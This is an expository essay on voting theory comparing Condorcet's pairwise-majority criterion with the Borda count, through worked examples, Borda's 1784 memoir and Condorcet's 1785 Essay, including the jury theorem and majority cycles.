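# The Condorcet Winner and the Borda–Condorcet Debate

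## What a Condorcet winner is, and how the Borda count differs

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would win a two-way vote against each of the other candidates. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and philosopher who argued in the 1780s that such a candidate ought to win. Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a mathematician and naval engineer who sat with Condorcet in the Paris Academy of Sciences, proposed giving candidates points for their place on each ballot and electing whoever has the highest total. Both men wanted to replace the ordinary election, in which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins, because it can elect someone whom most voters would have rejected in favour of a rival. The two methods often pick the same candidate. Theorists still disagree about which to follow when they don't, and the Stanford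 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the debate as unsettled.

### Every two-way contest from one set of ballots

Both methods start from ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates from best to worst. The standard assumptions are that voters rank every candidate, without ties, and are consistent, so that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Theorists call all the rankings in an election a profile, and write "3 ABC" to mean that three voters rank A first, B second and C third. Unless they say otherwise, they assume the ballots are sincere.

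Suppose nine voters must choose among three candidates, Left, Centre and Right.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 3 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 2 | Centre | Left | Right |

The plurality rule elects the candidate with the most first places. Here that is Left, with 4 against 3 for Right and 2 for Centre. Plurality is the most widely used voting method, and it uses only the first choice on each ballot.

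Every ballot shows whether its voter prefers Left or Centre, so we can tell how the two would fare against each other without a second election. The four voters in the first row rank Left above Centre, while the three in the second row and the two in the third rank Centre above Left. Centre therefore beats Left by 5 to 4. Counting how many voters rank each of two candidates above the other gives a pairwise majority. In the remaining pairs, Centre and Left each beat Right by 6 to 3.

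Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) compares candidates in a square table, where each cell gives the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above the column's. Such tables go back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century.

| | above Left | above Centre | above Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | – | 4 | 6 |
| Centre | 5 | – | 6 |
| Right | 3 | 3 | – |

With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ten candidates make 45 contests, and the same ballots decide all of them. Inferring the results from these ballots assumes that a voter who ranks Centre above Left in a field of three would still prefer Centre to Left if Right had not stood.

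A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate by pairwise majority, as Centre does here. Right loses to every other candidate, which makes Right the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects Left instead of the Condorcet winner, and with a small change to the ballots it elects the Condorcet loser. If the two Centre voters rank Right second and Left third, Left still has the most first places but loses to both Right and Centre, each by 5 to 4. Borda built the memoir he read to the Academy in 1784 around an example of this kind.

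### Uniqueness, majorities and ties

An election has at most one Condorcet winner, because two winners would each have to beat the other head-to-head. As Lahiri (2023) points out in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules*, a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first is always the Condorcet winner. Those voters also rank that candidate above every rival, so the candidate wins every head-to-head contest.

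The converse is false. Centre was the Condorcet winner with only two first places out of nine, and a Condorcet winner may have none. If three voters have the rankings ADBC, BDCA and CDAB, nobody ranks D first, but D beats each of A, B and C by two votes to one. Anyone who thinks of elections as contests for first choices will find D an odd winner. A fair part of the argument over Condorcet's idea concerns candidates like D, who are acceptable to everybody but nobody's first choice.

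Ties complicate the definition. Two candidates can tie when the number of voters is even, which is common, or when the ballot allows equal rankings. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) follows the usual practice of excluding voters who rank two candidates equally from the count for that pair. It also uses a distinction from the theorist Peter Fishburn's 1977 work between a strong Condorcet winner, who beats every other candidate, and a weak Condorcet winner, who beats or ties every other candidate.

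Weak winners need not be unique. If one voter submits ABC and another BAC, then A and B tie with each other and both beat C, so both are weak winners. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, object that a weak winner can also be a weak loser. With the ballots ABC and CBA, for example, every pair ties 1 to 1, so each candidate loses to nobody and beats nobody. Their remedy is an intermediate category, which *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) defines as a candidate who loses to no one and beats at least one rival. A and B both qualify on the ballots ABC and BAC, but no candidate qualifies when every pair ties. In what follows, "Condorcet winner" without an adjective means the strong kind.

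### When nobody beats everybody

There may be no Condorcet winner even without a single tie. Three voters suffice:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, and voters 2 and 3 rank C above A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. This is called a majority cycle. It arises even though each voter's own ranking is consistent, because a different pair of voters forms each majority. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would prefer one particular other candidate. Condorcet published this discovery in 1785 with a more complicated example. How often cycles occur in practice is a separate, empirical question.

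A cycle rules out a Condorcet winner only if no candidate outside it beats everyone in it. The three ballots that made D a Condorcet winner above are these same ballots with D inserted in second place. A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle, but D beats all three.

Because cycles are possible, the Condorcet criterion requires a voting method to elect the Condorcet winner only when there is one. Plurality fails this criterion, as the example with nine voters showed. A method that satisfies it still needs a way to handle elections without a Condorcet winner, and methods differ in how they do this. Black's procedure uses the Borda count in those elections. Minimax elects the candidate whose largest pairwise defeat is the smallest, and *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses it to compare Condorcet voting with other systems. On the three ballots above,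 any method that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must produce a three-way tie, because replacing A by B, B by C and C by A throughout gives the same three rankings.

### Counting points

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. With m candidates, the scale runs from m − 1 down to 0. The candidate with the highest total is the Borda winner. Borda gave 1 point for last place, which raises every total by the same amount and doesn't change the result.

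The Borda count is a scoring rule, meaning that it assigns fixed points to each rank and adds them up. Plurality is another scoring rule, with 1 point for first place and none for the rest. Formula One championships and the Eurovision Song Contest also use scoring rules, with races or juries in place of voters. Their point gaps are larger near the top of the scale, while those in the Borda count are all equal.

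For the nine voters, the Borda totals are Centre 11, Left 10 and Right 6, so the Borda count elects Centre, the Condorcet winner, which plurality had put last. Five voters are enough for the Borda and Condorcet winners to differ, as when three rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA.

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, and A also has a majority of first places. Under the Borda count, A gets 2 points from each of three ballots and 0 from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of the first three ballots and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C gets 2 points. B is therefore the Borda winner, even though three of the five voters prefer A to B.

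Changing the scale of points would not fix this. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, describe any scoring rule for three candidates by a single number s, the value of second place when first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Plurality has s = 0, and the Borda count has s = ½. Among the five voters, A scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3s, so A wins alone only if s is below ⅓. Among the nine voters, Left scores 4 + 2s and Centre scores 2 + 7s, so Centre wins alone only if s is above ⅖. No value of s meets both conditions, so these two elections prove that no scoring rule for three candidates satisfies the Condorcet criterion.

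### A verdict or a measure

Both Condorcet's method and the Borda count can be calculated from pairwise comparisons, so the distinction between pairs and ranks doesn't quite separate them. A candidate earns a point on a ballot for each rival ranked below them, so the Borda count of X equals the number of voters who rank X above Y, plus the number who rank X above Z, and so on through all the rivals. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) uses this identity and adds that the Borda count is the only scoring rule whose outcome depends solely on the pairwise results. In the table for the nine voters, Centre's row gives a Borda count of 5 + 6 = 11, Left's gives 4 + 6 = 10, and Right's gives 3 + 3 = 6.

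Both methods use the same table, which gives N(X,Y), the number of voters who rank X above Y, for each pair of candidates. With n voters and no tied rankings, X is the Condorcet winner if N(X,Y) is greater than n/2 for every rival Y. X is the Borda winner if the sum of N(X,Y) over all rivals is larger than any other candidate's sum.

This also limits how far the two standards can disagree, even though the Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. With n voters and m candidates, the average Borda count is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes against each of the m − 1 rivals, so it always finishes above the average, and a Condorcet loser always finishes below it. Zwicker (2016) concludes in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* that a Borda winner is never a Condorcet loser. The Borda count is the only scoring rule with this guarantee, a result that Doi and Nakamura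 credit to Fishburn and William Gehrlein in 1976.

The methods differ in whether the size of a win matters. Among the five voters, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, while B loses to A but beats C by 5 to 0. Counting victories puts A ahead of B by 2 to 1, but adding votes, as the Borda count does, puts B ahead by 7 to 6. A four-candidate example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same pattern with 21 voters and no majority of first places for any candidate. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. But B also beats A by 13 to 8 and beats D by 21 to 0, so B wins the Borda count with 44 points to C's 38.

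The hard question is whether B's 5 to 0 win over C should help B against A. If the two BCA ballots are changed to BAC, no voter's preference between A and B changes, and A still beats B 3 to 2. But A now has 8 points to B's 7, so the Borda count elects A instead of B. The winner changed only because two voters moved C, a candidate with no prospect of winning, below A.

Grossi gives a stylised version of the Bush–Gore presidential contest, taken from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, in which the same effect is larger. Gore is the Condorcet winner among 100,000 voters, beating Bush by 51,000 to 49,000. But Bush wins the Borda count by 246,000 to 200,000, because 48,000 of his supporters rank the minor candidate Pat Buchanan second, ahead of Gore. If they moved Buchanan to the bottom of their ballots and kept the other candidates in the same order, Gore would win by 248,000 to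 246,000, though the vote between Gore and Bush would be unchanged.

Defenders of Borda can answer that a voter who puts another candidate between B and A has ranked A further below B than a voter who puts A directly after B, and that a method that ignores this difference discards part of the ballot. Defenders of Condorcet reply that a ranking records the order of a voter's preferences, not their strength. A voter who ranks two candidates one place apart may have a stronger preference between them than a voter who ranks them two places apart, and the size of the gap also depends on who else is running.

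The mathematician Donald Saari and the philosopher Michael Dummett have both argued for electing the Borda winner, while Mathias Risse and Steven Brams defend the Condorcet winner. Barberà and Bossert therefore overstate the agreement when they write that the demand to elect a strong Condorcet winner is "in essence, universally accepted". The two sides disagree about what a comparison between two candidates is for. If it is meant to give a yes-or-no verdict, 3 to 2 settles the matter as fully as 5 to 0, and A should win. If it is meant to measure support, which is then added to the other measures, B should win.

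## Borda's memoir on elections, read in 1784

Borda set out his points method in a nine-page memoir, but elections were a sideline for him. He was born at Dax in south-west France in 1733 and trained as a military engineer. The Academy of Sciences elected him in 1756 for a paper on the flight of projectiles. Fichot (1933) says in *Cérémonie du deuxième centenaire de la naissance du chevalier Charles de Borda* that he had never been to sea when the navy took him on at Brest. He went on to chart the Canary Islands, test marine clocks and command ships in the American War of Independence, until the British captured him in the Caribbean in 1782. He later helped to establish the metre. Gillmor's entry *Borda, Jean-Charles*, in the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, ranks his work on fluids and on measuring instruments as his most important.

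A post in naval construction, which Fichot dates to 1783, let Borda settle in Paris and take a regular part in the Academy's business. According to Barnett's *The French Connection*, this included voting on a ranked list of candidates for membership, which the members sent to the king, who didn't have to follow it. Borda read his memoir to the Academy on 21 July 1784, according to the minutes reproduced in Brian's *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* (2008). It appeared that year in a volume for 1781, with a footnote tracing its ideas to 1770, a date that historians can't confirm. The minutes list it as a paper on the probability of elections, but Brian notes that it deals only with the arithmetic of votes.

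### The fault in the ordinary election

Borda begins *On elections by ballot* with a belief he had never heard anyone dispute, that the candidate with the most votes is the one the electors prefer. He accepts this for two candidates but rejects it for three or more.

Borda's example has 21 electors and three candidates. Thirteen electors prefer both B and C to A, and the other eight prefer A to both. A therefore loses to each rival by 13 to 8, and Borda concludes that the electors' wish would exclude A. But if seven of the thirteen like B best and six like C best, the ordinary count gives A 8 votes, B 7 and C 6, and A wins. Borda hasn't yet said how A's eight supporters rank B and C, but their ranking of those two doesn't affect A's losses.

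A wins only because B and C divide the thirteen votes almost equally. Borda compares B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third.

Borda traces the fault to the ballot. An elector who writes down B's name puts B above everyone else but does not say where C stands. Borda thinks this matters because, if two candidates are otherwise equal, the one ranked higher by the electors who voted for somebody else has the better claim. He concludes that a good election must let each elector judge every candidate against each of the others. Electors can do this either by ranking all the candidates on one ballot, which he calls an election by order of merit, or by voting on every pair separately, in what he calls particular elections.

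### From places to points

For the election by order of merit, Borda writes *a* for the merit that an elector attributes to the last place, *a* + *b* for the next place up, *a* + 2*b* for the one above that, and so on. A candidate's total is the sum of these values over all the ballots. Borda observes that *a* and *b* can have any values. Each ballot gives every candidate at least *a*, so *a* adds the same amount to every total, and *b* only scales the differences. Setting both to 1 gives 3, 2 and 1 points for three candidates.

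To apply this he has to complete the ballots. One of A's eight supporters puts B second, and the other seven put C second.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A has 8 first places and 13 last places, for 24 + 13 = 37 points. B has 7 first, 7 second and 7 third places, for 21 + 14 + 7 = 42. C has 6 first, 14 second and 1 third, for 18 + 28 + 1 = 47. The order is C, B, A, the reverse of the ordinary count.

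Whether last place earns 1 point or 0 makes no difference if everyone ranks every candidate, as Borda assumes. Emerson (2013), in *The original Borda count and partial voting*, points out that the choice can matter if voters may leave candidates off. If a first preference earns full points however short the ballot, voters do best to name only one candidate, and if everybody does so, the count becomes the plurality rule that Borda was attacking. Emerson reads Borda's scale as starting from the last name the voter writes down, so a ballot with one name earns that candidate 1 point. This removes the incentive to name only one, though Borda never discusses incomplete ballots.

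### Why the steps should be equal

Everything so far assumes that the step from third place to second is worth as much as the step from second to first. Borda argues for this from a single ballot, ABC. The elector thinks B worse than A and better than C, but we have no reason to say that the elector meant to place B's merit nearer to one than to the other. Borda concludes that A's superiority over B must count the same as B's superiority over C.

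The political scientist Alfred de Grazia, who translated the memoir, attacked this step in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953). He granted that we have no reason to place B nearer to A than to C, but answered that "this negative statement does not justify its opposite". Not knowing where B stands does not show that B stands halfway. An elector who thinks A and B both excellent and C hopeless fills in the same ballot as one who thinks only A is fit for the post.

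De Grazia is right about any one ballot, but he passes over one of Borda's premises, possibly because his translation obscures it. In Richard Pulskamp's translation, B is "equally susceptible to all the degrees of merit" between A's and C's, while in De Grazia's, B "has received" them. If every position between A and C is equally likely, B's average position is exactly halfway, so equal steps are a sensible estimate when we know only an elector's ranking. Borda doesn't spell this out, but the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later built an argument of this kind from probabilities.

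An estimate of this sort can be wrong for every elector and still give good totals if the errors are unrelated and there are enough ballots for them to cancel. But the errors may well be related. If everyone who votes ABC regards B as nearly A's equal, the points understate B's merit on all of those ballots, and adding more electors who think the same way won't correct the totals.

If equal steps are taken literally, as a claim about what an elector thinks, they become inconsistent when the field changes. On the ballot ABC, equal steps make A's lead over B the same size as B's lead over C. If D then enters and the elector ranks D between A and B, equal steps on the ballot ADBC make A's lead over B twice B's lead over C, although the elector's opinion of A, B and C hasn't changed. The change makes some sense if the steps are only an estimate, since finding that D fits between A and B is evidence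 of a wide gap there. But the points still depend on who is standing as well as on what the elector thinks of A and B. De Grazia warned for a similar reason that rival factions would take a keen interest in the number of candidates, though he thought the plurality rule had the same weakness.

The assumption of equal steps matters more in some elections than in others. Let s again be the value of second place when first place is worth 1 and last place 0. On Borda's 21 ballots, A scores 8, B scores 7 + 7s and C scores 6 + 14s. All three tie when s is 1/7. Below that value the order is A, B, C, as in the ordinary count, and above it the order is C, B, A. C therefore wins whenever a second place is worth more than a seventh of a first place, so Borda's example does not require equal steps. The result for the three ABC and two BCA ballots discussed earlier depends more on the assumption, because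 the winner changes at s = ⅓.

Borda gives a separate and much shorter argument for treating the electors alike. Because they are equals, he writes, a given place must count the same whoever assigns it. This justifies giving every elector the same 3, 2 and 1 points. But he also says that corresponding places imply the same degree of merit, which doesn't follow. An elector who can hardly tell the candidates apart sees less difference in merit between first and last place than one who dreads C's victory, even though both have an equal right to vote.

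Writing for the Mathematical Association of America, Barnett treats equal points for every elector as the method's essential assumption, and equal steps between ranks as unnecessary for today's Borda count. That may describe how some classrooms teach it, but voting theorists use equal steps to distinguish the Borda count from other scoring rules.

### Points as votes won in pairs

Borda next considers the particular elections. With three candidates, these are A against B, A against C and B against C. To get a single result from them, he adds up each candidate's votes, and he proves that this gives the same result as the points.

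If A has y first places, x second places and z third places among E electors, A scores 3y + 2x + z points on the scale of 3, 2 and 1. Since y + x + z = E, this equals 2y + x + E. In the pairwise votes, an elector who ranks A first votes for A twice, once against B and once against C. An elector who ranks A second votes for A once, and an elector who ranks A third never does. A therefore receives 2y + x votes, which is E fewer than A's points. The same holds for B and C, so both methods give the same order and the same margins.

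Borda says that the proof extends to elections with more candidates but doesn't write it out. It does extend, because his scale always gives a candidate one point more than the number of rivals ranked below that candidate.

In the example the sums are these:

| | Votes in pairs | Total | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 against B, 8 against C | 16 | 37 |
| B | 13 against A, 8 against C | 21 | 42 |
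| C | 13 against A, 13 against B | 26 | 47 |

The volume for 1781 also contains a summary of the memoir, and Brian attributes this summary to Condorcet as the Academy's secretary. The summary gives different figures for the example. All eight of A's supporters put C second, so the pairwise totals are 16, 20 and 27.

Borda assumes that any set of pairwise results could have come from a set of rankings, but the reason he gives supports only the converse, that rankings determine the pairwise results. If the electors voted separately on each pair, and all 21 chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of rankings could produce those results, because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices. The theorem holds when each elector's pairwise votes all follow from a single ranking.

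De Grazia doubted the equivalence for another reason. He thought a series of pairwise votes would leave room for deals between factions, and that people might not vote as their rankings implied. He may be right about how people would behave, but this doesn't affect Borda's algebra, which concerns fixed and sincere preferences.

Stefansson (1991), in *Borda's method applied*, identifies the pairwise form with the scoring of chess tournaments. The comparison works if we treat each of the 21 electors' ballots as a small tournament in which every candidate plays every other, and add up the scores. Borda's method always adds the votes, whereas if each pair of candidates played a single match decided by majority, C would score 2, B 1 and A 0, whatever the size of each majority.

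Borda recommends the ranked ballot because it is much quicker than pairwise voting, which would require 190 separate votes for twenty candidates. He thought the two forms equivalent and the pairwise one awkward, so it isn't obvious why he included it. Barnett suggests that he may have wanted to reassure colleagues who distrusted points, since nobody disputes how to decide an election between two people.

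C beats both A and B by 13 to 8, so C is the Condorcet winner. Barnett observes that Borda doesn't remark on this. Borda had treated A's defeats by both rivals as sufficient reason to exclude A, and he could easily have concluded that a candidate who defeats both rivals should win. Instead, he gives C the election for having the largest total. Both reasons favor C on these ballots, so the example doesn't show which one he would have kept if they had conflicted. The last part of the memoir gives a better indication.

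### How large a plurality is safe

Borda closes with a question about the ordinary method: how many votes must the leader have before we can be certain that an election by order of merit would choose the same person? Let there be m candidates and E electors, and let A have y votes and the runner-up B have z. In the worst case for A, everyone who didn't vote for A ranks A last, and everyone who didn't vote for B ranks B second. A then has my + (E − y) points, and B has mz + (m − 1)(E − z). A is certain to beat B only if

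my + E − y > mz + (m − 1)(E − z),

which simplifies to

y > (z + (m − 2)E)/(m − 1).

The inequality as printed has a slip on B's side, but the result that Borda takes from it is correct. With two candidates it becomes y > z, so the ordinary method is exact there and, he says, only there. With more candidates the danger is greatest when B has every vote that A lacks. Putting z = E − y gives

y > E(m − 1)/m.

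The leader in first-place votes is sure to win on points, however the other votes are split, only with more than two thirds of the votes among three candidates or more than three quarters among four. With Borda's 21 electors and three candidates, the leader needs at least 15 votes, and A had 8. A leader whose opponents are divided can be sure of winning with fewer. If A has 13 votes and B and C have 4 each, A gets at least 47 points and neither rival can get more than 46.

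Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, prove the same threshold for the Borda count, citing a calculation from 2002, and compare it with those of other methods. For three candidates, with s again the value of second place, a scoring rule guarantees victory to any candidate with more than 1/(2 − s) of the first-place votes. This threshold is one half under plurality and two thirds under the Borda count. Raising s raises the threshold, so a candidate with a larger majority of first-place votes can still lose.

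Suppose that 12 of the 21 electors vote ABC and 9 vote BCA. A beats each rival by 12 to 9, but B wins under the order of merit, by 51 points to 45. By Borda's threshold, A's 12 first places don't establish that the electors want A. At the start of the memoir, however, he tested the electors' wish by comparing candidates in pairs, and by that test 11 first places would always be enough, because a candidate with more than half the first places beats everyone. By the end, "the wish of the electors" means the highest total of points, a change Borda doesn't mention. De Grazia complained that Borda relies on a majority principle without ever defining it, and in this example the winner depends on the definition.

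The stricter threshold has some merit because it stops a bare majority from forcing its favourite on everyone else. For this reason, Kondratev and Nesterov place the Borda count among the methods that best protect minorities, though they decline to say which method is best overall. The Borda count also never elects a Condorcet loser, so it was certain to correct the fault Borda began with, however the thirteen electors who ranked A last divided between B and C.

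When there are as many candidates as electors, the threshold is exactly E − 1, and with more candidates it is higher. The leader needs more votes than that, so only a unanimous vote is safe. With 21 of each, a candidate whom 20 electors rank first and one ranks last has 20 × 21 + 1 = 421 points, the same as a rival with 20 second places and one first place. Borda found this result extraordinary and thought it might justify the practice of "a nation of the North" in electing its king. The summary in the Academy's volume names Poland, whose law required unanimity and allowed any nobleman to stand, so candidates could outnumber electors. It calls the coincidence singular but expresses doubt that the lawmakers had any such calculation in mind.

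This is a weak defence of the Polish rule in any case. The threshold shows when single-name ballots are enough to determine the result of a ranked count. When they aren't enough, the obvious course is to ask the electors for their rankings, as Borda recommended in most of his memoir. In his last sentence, he remarks that societies and companies that deliberate are holding elections among opinions, and that the same rules also apply to them.

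## Condorcet's Essay of 1785 and the pairwise method

Borda wanted an election to show whom the electors preferred, while Condorcet wanted to know how likely they were to be right. His *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions* (1785) treats a vote as a judgement about something true or false, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether A would serve the public better than B, and assumes that any voter may be mistaken. Condorcet tried to work out how able the voters must be, and how large their majority, for others to have good reason to trust the result.

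Condorcet announced the book to the Academy on 14 July 1784, a week before Borda read his memoir. Three days after the announcement, two referees reported in the book's favour, so quickly that Brian suspects Condorcet wrote the report himself. The book has 304 pages of mathematics and a 191-page preface that explains the results in words. Elections among several candidates take up a small part of both.

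In extracts from the preface that Barnett translates, Condorcet gives a short history of majority rule. He thinks people first accepted it to keep the peace rather than to avoid error, since one side had to give way and the larger side was also the stronger. By his day, representatives and officials made most decisions on everybody's behalf, and he argues that those who command the public force should use it only to support correct decisions. Following the historian Keith Baker, Urken argues in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* that, on Condorcet's view, it is rational for a citizen to submit to a collective judgement only if the group is more likely to be right than the citizen is.

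### When a majority is probably right

The simplest case in the Essay has an odd number of voters and two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumes that the voters are equally able, so each has the same probability v of choosing correctly. He also assumes that they vote in good faith and that none influences another, which in modern terms makes their errors independent. In what theorists now call the jury theorem, he proves that as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 if v is greater than ½ and falls towards 0 if v is less than ½.

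With n voters, the probability that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) vᵏ(1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the probability of a correct majority. If v is 0.6, three voters reach a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. For five voters the figure is 0.683, for nine it is 0.733, and for 101 it is about 0.98. If v is 0.4, three voters are right with probability 0.352, and 101 voters are right only about one time in fifty.

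To see why size helps, add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both of them are right, and they overturn a right one if both are wrong. For a group of n = 2q + 1 voters, the net gain from adding two more is

C(n, q) (v(1 − v))^(q + 1) (2v − 1),

which is positive if v is above ½ and negative if it is below. Going from one voter to three with v at 0.6, the gain is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which takes 0.6 to 0.648. Condorcet proved his result by adding up terms of this kind.

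All this applies before anyone has counted the votes. Afterwards we also know the size of the majority. If neither option was likelier than the other to begin with, a decision by m votes to n is correct with odds of

(v/(1 − v))ᵐ⁻ⁿ to 1.

The formula depends only on the lead, m − n. A vote of 12 to 2 therefore deserves the same confidence as a vote of 55 to 45, provided that v is the same in both groups. That is a strong assumption, since a split of 55 to 45 is a sign that the voters find the question hard.

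Condorcet used calculations like this to set standards for courts. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, opens with the figure 0.999993, which Condorcet calculated to express the acceptable risk of a false conviction, about seven in a million. By the formula above, jurors who are right nine times in ten meet that standard with a lead of 6 votes, while those who are right six times in ten need a lead of 30.

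If a group demands a larger lead, it may reach no decision at all. A very large assembly that requires a two-thirds majority is almost certain to decide correctly when v is above ⅔, but it will almost never decide anything when v lies between ⅓ and ⅔. Condorcet wanted a group to be unlikely to decide wrongly, likely to decide correctly and likely to reach a decision. He also wanted people to be able to trust a decision that passed by the narrowest margin allowed. His count of these requirements varies between five, four and two in different places.

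Independence is probably the weakest of the theorem's assumptions. If a hundred voters all take their opinion from one pamphlet, they are no more reliable than its author. The condition that v exceed ½ matters just as much, because below ½ a larger electorate makes the majority less likely to be right. Condorcet knew that he had begun with the easy case, and in the fourth part of the Essay he considers voters who differ in ability, influence one another or vote in bad faith. Urken notes that Condorcet repeatedly ranks the voters' competence above every other feature of a voting system. Condorcet ends the preface's discussion of elections by warning that if the voters are ignorant, a rule strict enough to prevent false decisions will prevent nearly all decisions, and bad laws will stay in force.

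### Rankings as sets of propositions

Before turning to rankings, Condorcet considers voters who each name one of three options. He shows that if each voter is more likely to name the right option than either of the others, the right option is almost certain to lead in a large enough electorate, even if fewer than half the voters name it. Plurality rule can therefore work under his own premises. It fails when the best option is not the most likely first choice, and ballots that name only one option don't show when this has happened.

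Condorcet, like Borda, asks each voter to rank the candidates instead of naming only one. He then breaks each ranking into propositions about pairs. The ranking ACB becomes "A is better than C", "A is better than B" and "C is better than B". Each proposition is either true or false, like a verdict in a trial, so the theory of two-way decisions can apply to it.

Three candidates make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives eight possible sets of propositions.

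| Better of A and B | Better of A and C | Better of B and C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | ABC |
| A | A | C | ACB |
| B | A | B | BAC |
| B | C | B | BCA |
| A | C | C | CAB |
| B | C | C | CBA |
| A | C | B | none |
| B | A | C | none |

With three candidates, there are eight possible sets of pairwise propositions. Each candidate beats both others in two of the sets. The last two sets are contradictory because their propositions run in a circle. With m candidates there are 2 to the power m(m − 1)/2 possible sets and m × (m − 1) × … × 1 rankings. Four candidates give 64 sets and 24 rankings, and five give 1,024 sets and 120 rankings, so most of the sets are contradictory in both cases. These figures don't measure how often voters produce a contradiction, since some sets are far likelier than others.

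Rankings broken up in this way fit the original model poorly. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so the three judgements on a ballot can't be independent of one another, even if the voters are. Condorcet nevertheless assesses each proposition by its own majority.

### Sixty voters and three candidates

His main example in the preface has 60 voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
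|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | C | B |
| 19 | B | C | A |
| 16 | C | B | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

In an ordinary election A would win with 23 votes, against 19 for B and 18 for C. The propositions point the other way:

- C is better than A, by 37 to 23.
- C is better than B, by 41 to 19.
- B is better than A, by 35 to 25.

The pairwise majorities together form the ranking CBA, the exact reverse of the ranking by first-place votes. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, and A, which has the most first places, is the Condorcet loser. If each voter has a 0.6 chance of judging any pair correctly, the odds are about 290 to 1 that C is better than A and about 7,500 to 1 that C is better than B.

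As Barnett points out, the Borda count also elects C here. The totals are 78 for C, 54 for B and 48 for A. The example is therefore an argument against plurality, but it gives no reason to prefer Condorcet's method to Borda's. Condorcet needed a different set of ballots for his argument against Borda's points, which is also in the preface.

Condorcet considers the ordinary election safe only if the winner must have more than half the votes and the electors can postpone the choice when nobody does. Even then, he notes, the rule can leave a candidate with very strong support unelected. C, for example, is first on only 18 of the 60 ballots, well short of the 31 needed, although 37 voters prefer C to A and 41 prefer C to B.

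Condorcet concludes that voters should rank the candidates and that the majority on each pair should decide the result. Borda added up the pairwise votes, whereas Barnett describes Condorcet as using them only to find who wins each pair and then discarding them. That description is accurate when the majorities are consistent with one another, but Condorcet needs the vote totals again when they conflict.

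### A cycle with the same first choices

To show how the majorities can conflict, Condorcet leaves the first places exactly as they were and alters only the lower ones.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | B | C |
| 17 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 8 | C | B | A |

C still defeats A, by 35 votes to 25, but now loses to B by 42 to 18, and B in turn loses to A by 33 to 27. These results form one of the two contradictory sets. An ordinary election would again give A 23 votes, B 19 and C 18, so first choices alone cannot distinguish this electorate from the previous one, in which C beat both rivals.

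Later writers called the cycle a paradox, but Urken reports that Condorcet regarded it simply as an effect of voting, and that it interested him because it could stop a group from reaching a correct choice. If v is 0.6 and we take each pair by itself, his theory gives odds of 11 to 1 that A is better than B, 58 to 1 that C is better than A, and nearly 17,000 to 1 that B is better than C. These propositions can't all be true, so at least one majority must be mistaken, and we have the least reason to believe the smallest one.

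Condorcet says in the preface that such contradictions arise only where opinion is uncertain. They can't occur, he says, if one candidate has more than half the first places, or if a proposition needs "a plurality of one third" to count. He seems to mean a lead of one third of the votes, which is a two-thirds majority. For three candidates he is right, if the majority must exceed two thirds. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three propositions in a cycle, so with n voters the three majorities total at most 2n votes and can't all exceed 2n/3. In the example they total 110 out of a possible 120.

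The safeguard fails with four candidates. On the ballots ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one. Even with three candidates, it prevents a cycle by leaving some pairs undecided. In Condorcet's example, only B's majority over C, with 42 votes, would count, so A would not be ranked against either of them. An academy that can leave a place vacant might accept this, but Condorcet needed a further rule for elections that must produce a winner.

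### Two instructions for breaking a cycle

In the preface, Condorcet says that electors who must choose somebody should take the majority propositions in order, starting with the one that has the largest majority. They should pronounce the result from these propositions "as soon as they form one" and ignore the less probable propositions that follow. In his example, the electors accept B over C, with 42 votes, and then C over A, with 35. These two propositions give the ranking BCA, so B wins, and the 33 votes for A over B have no effect.

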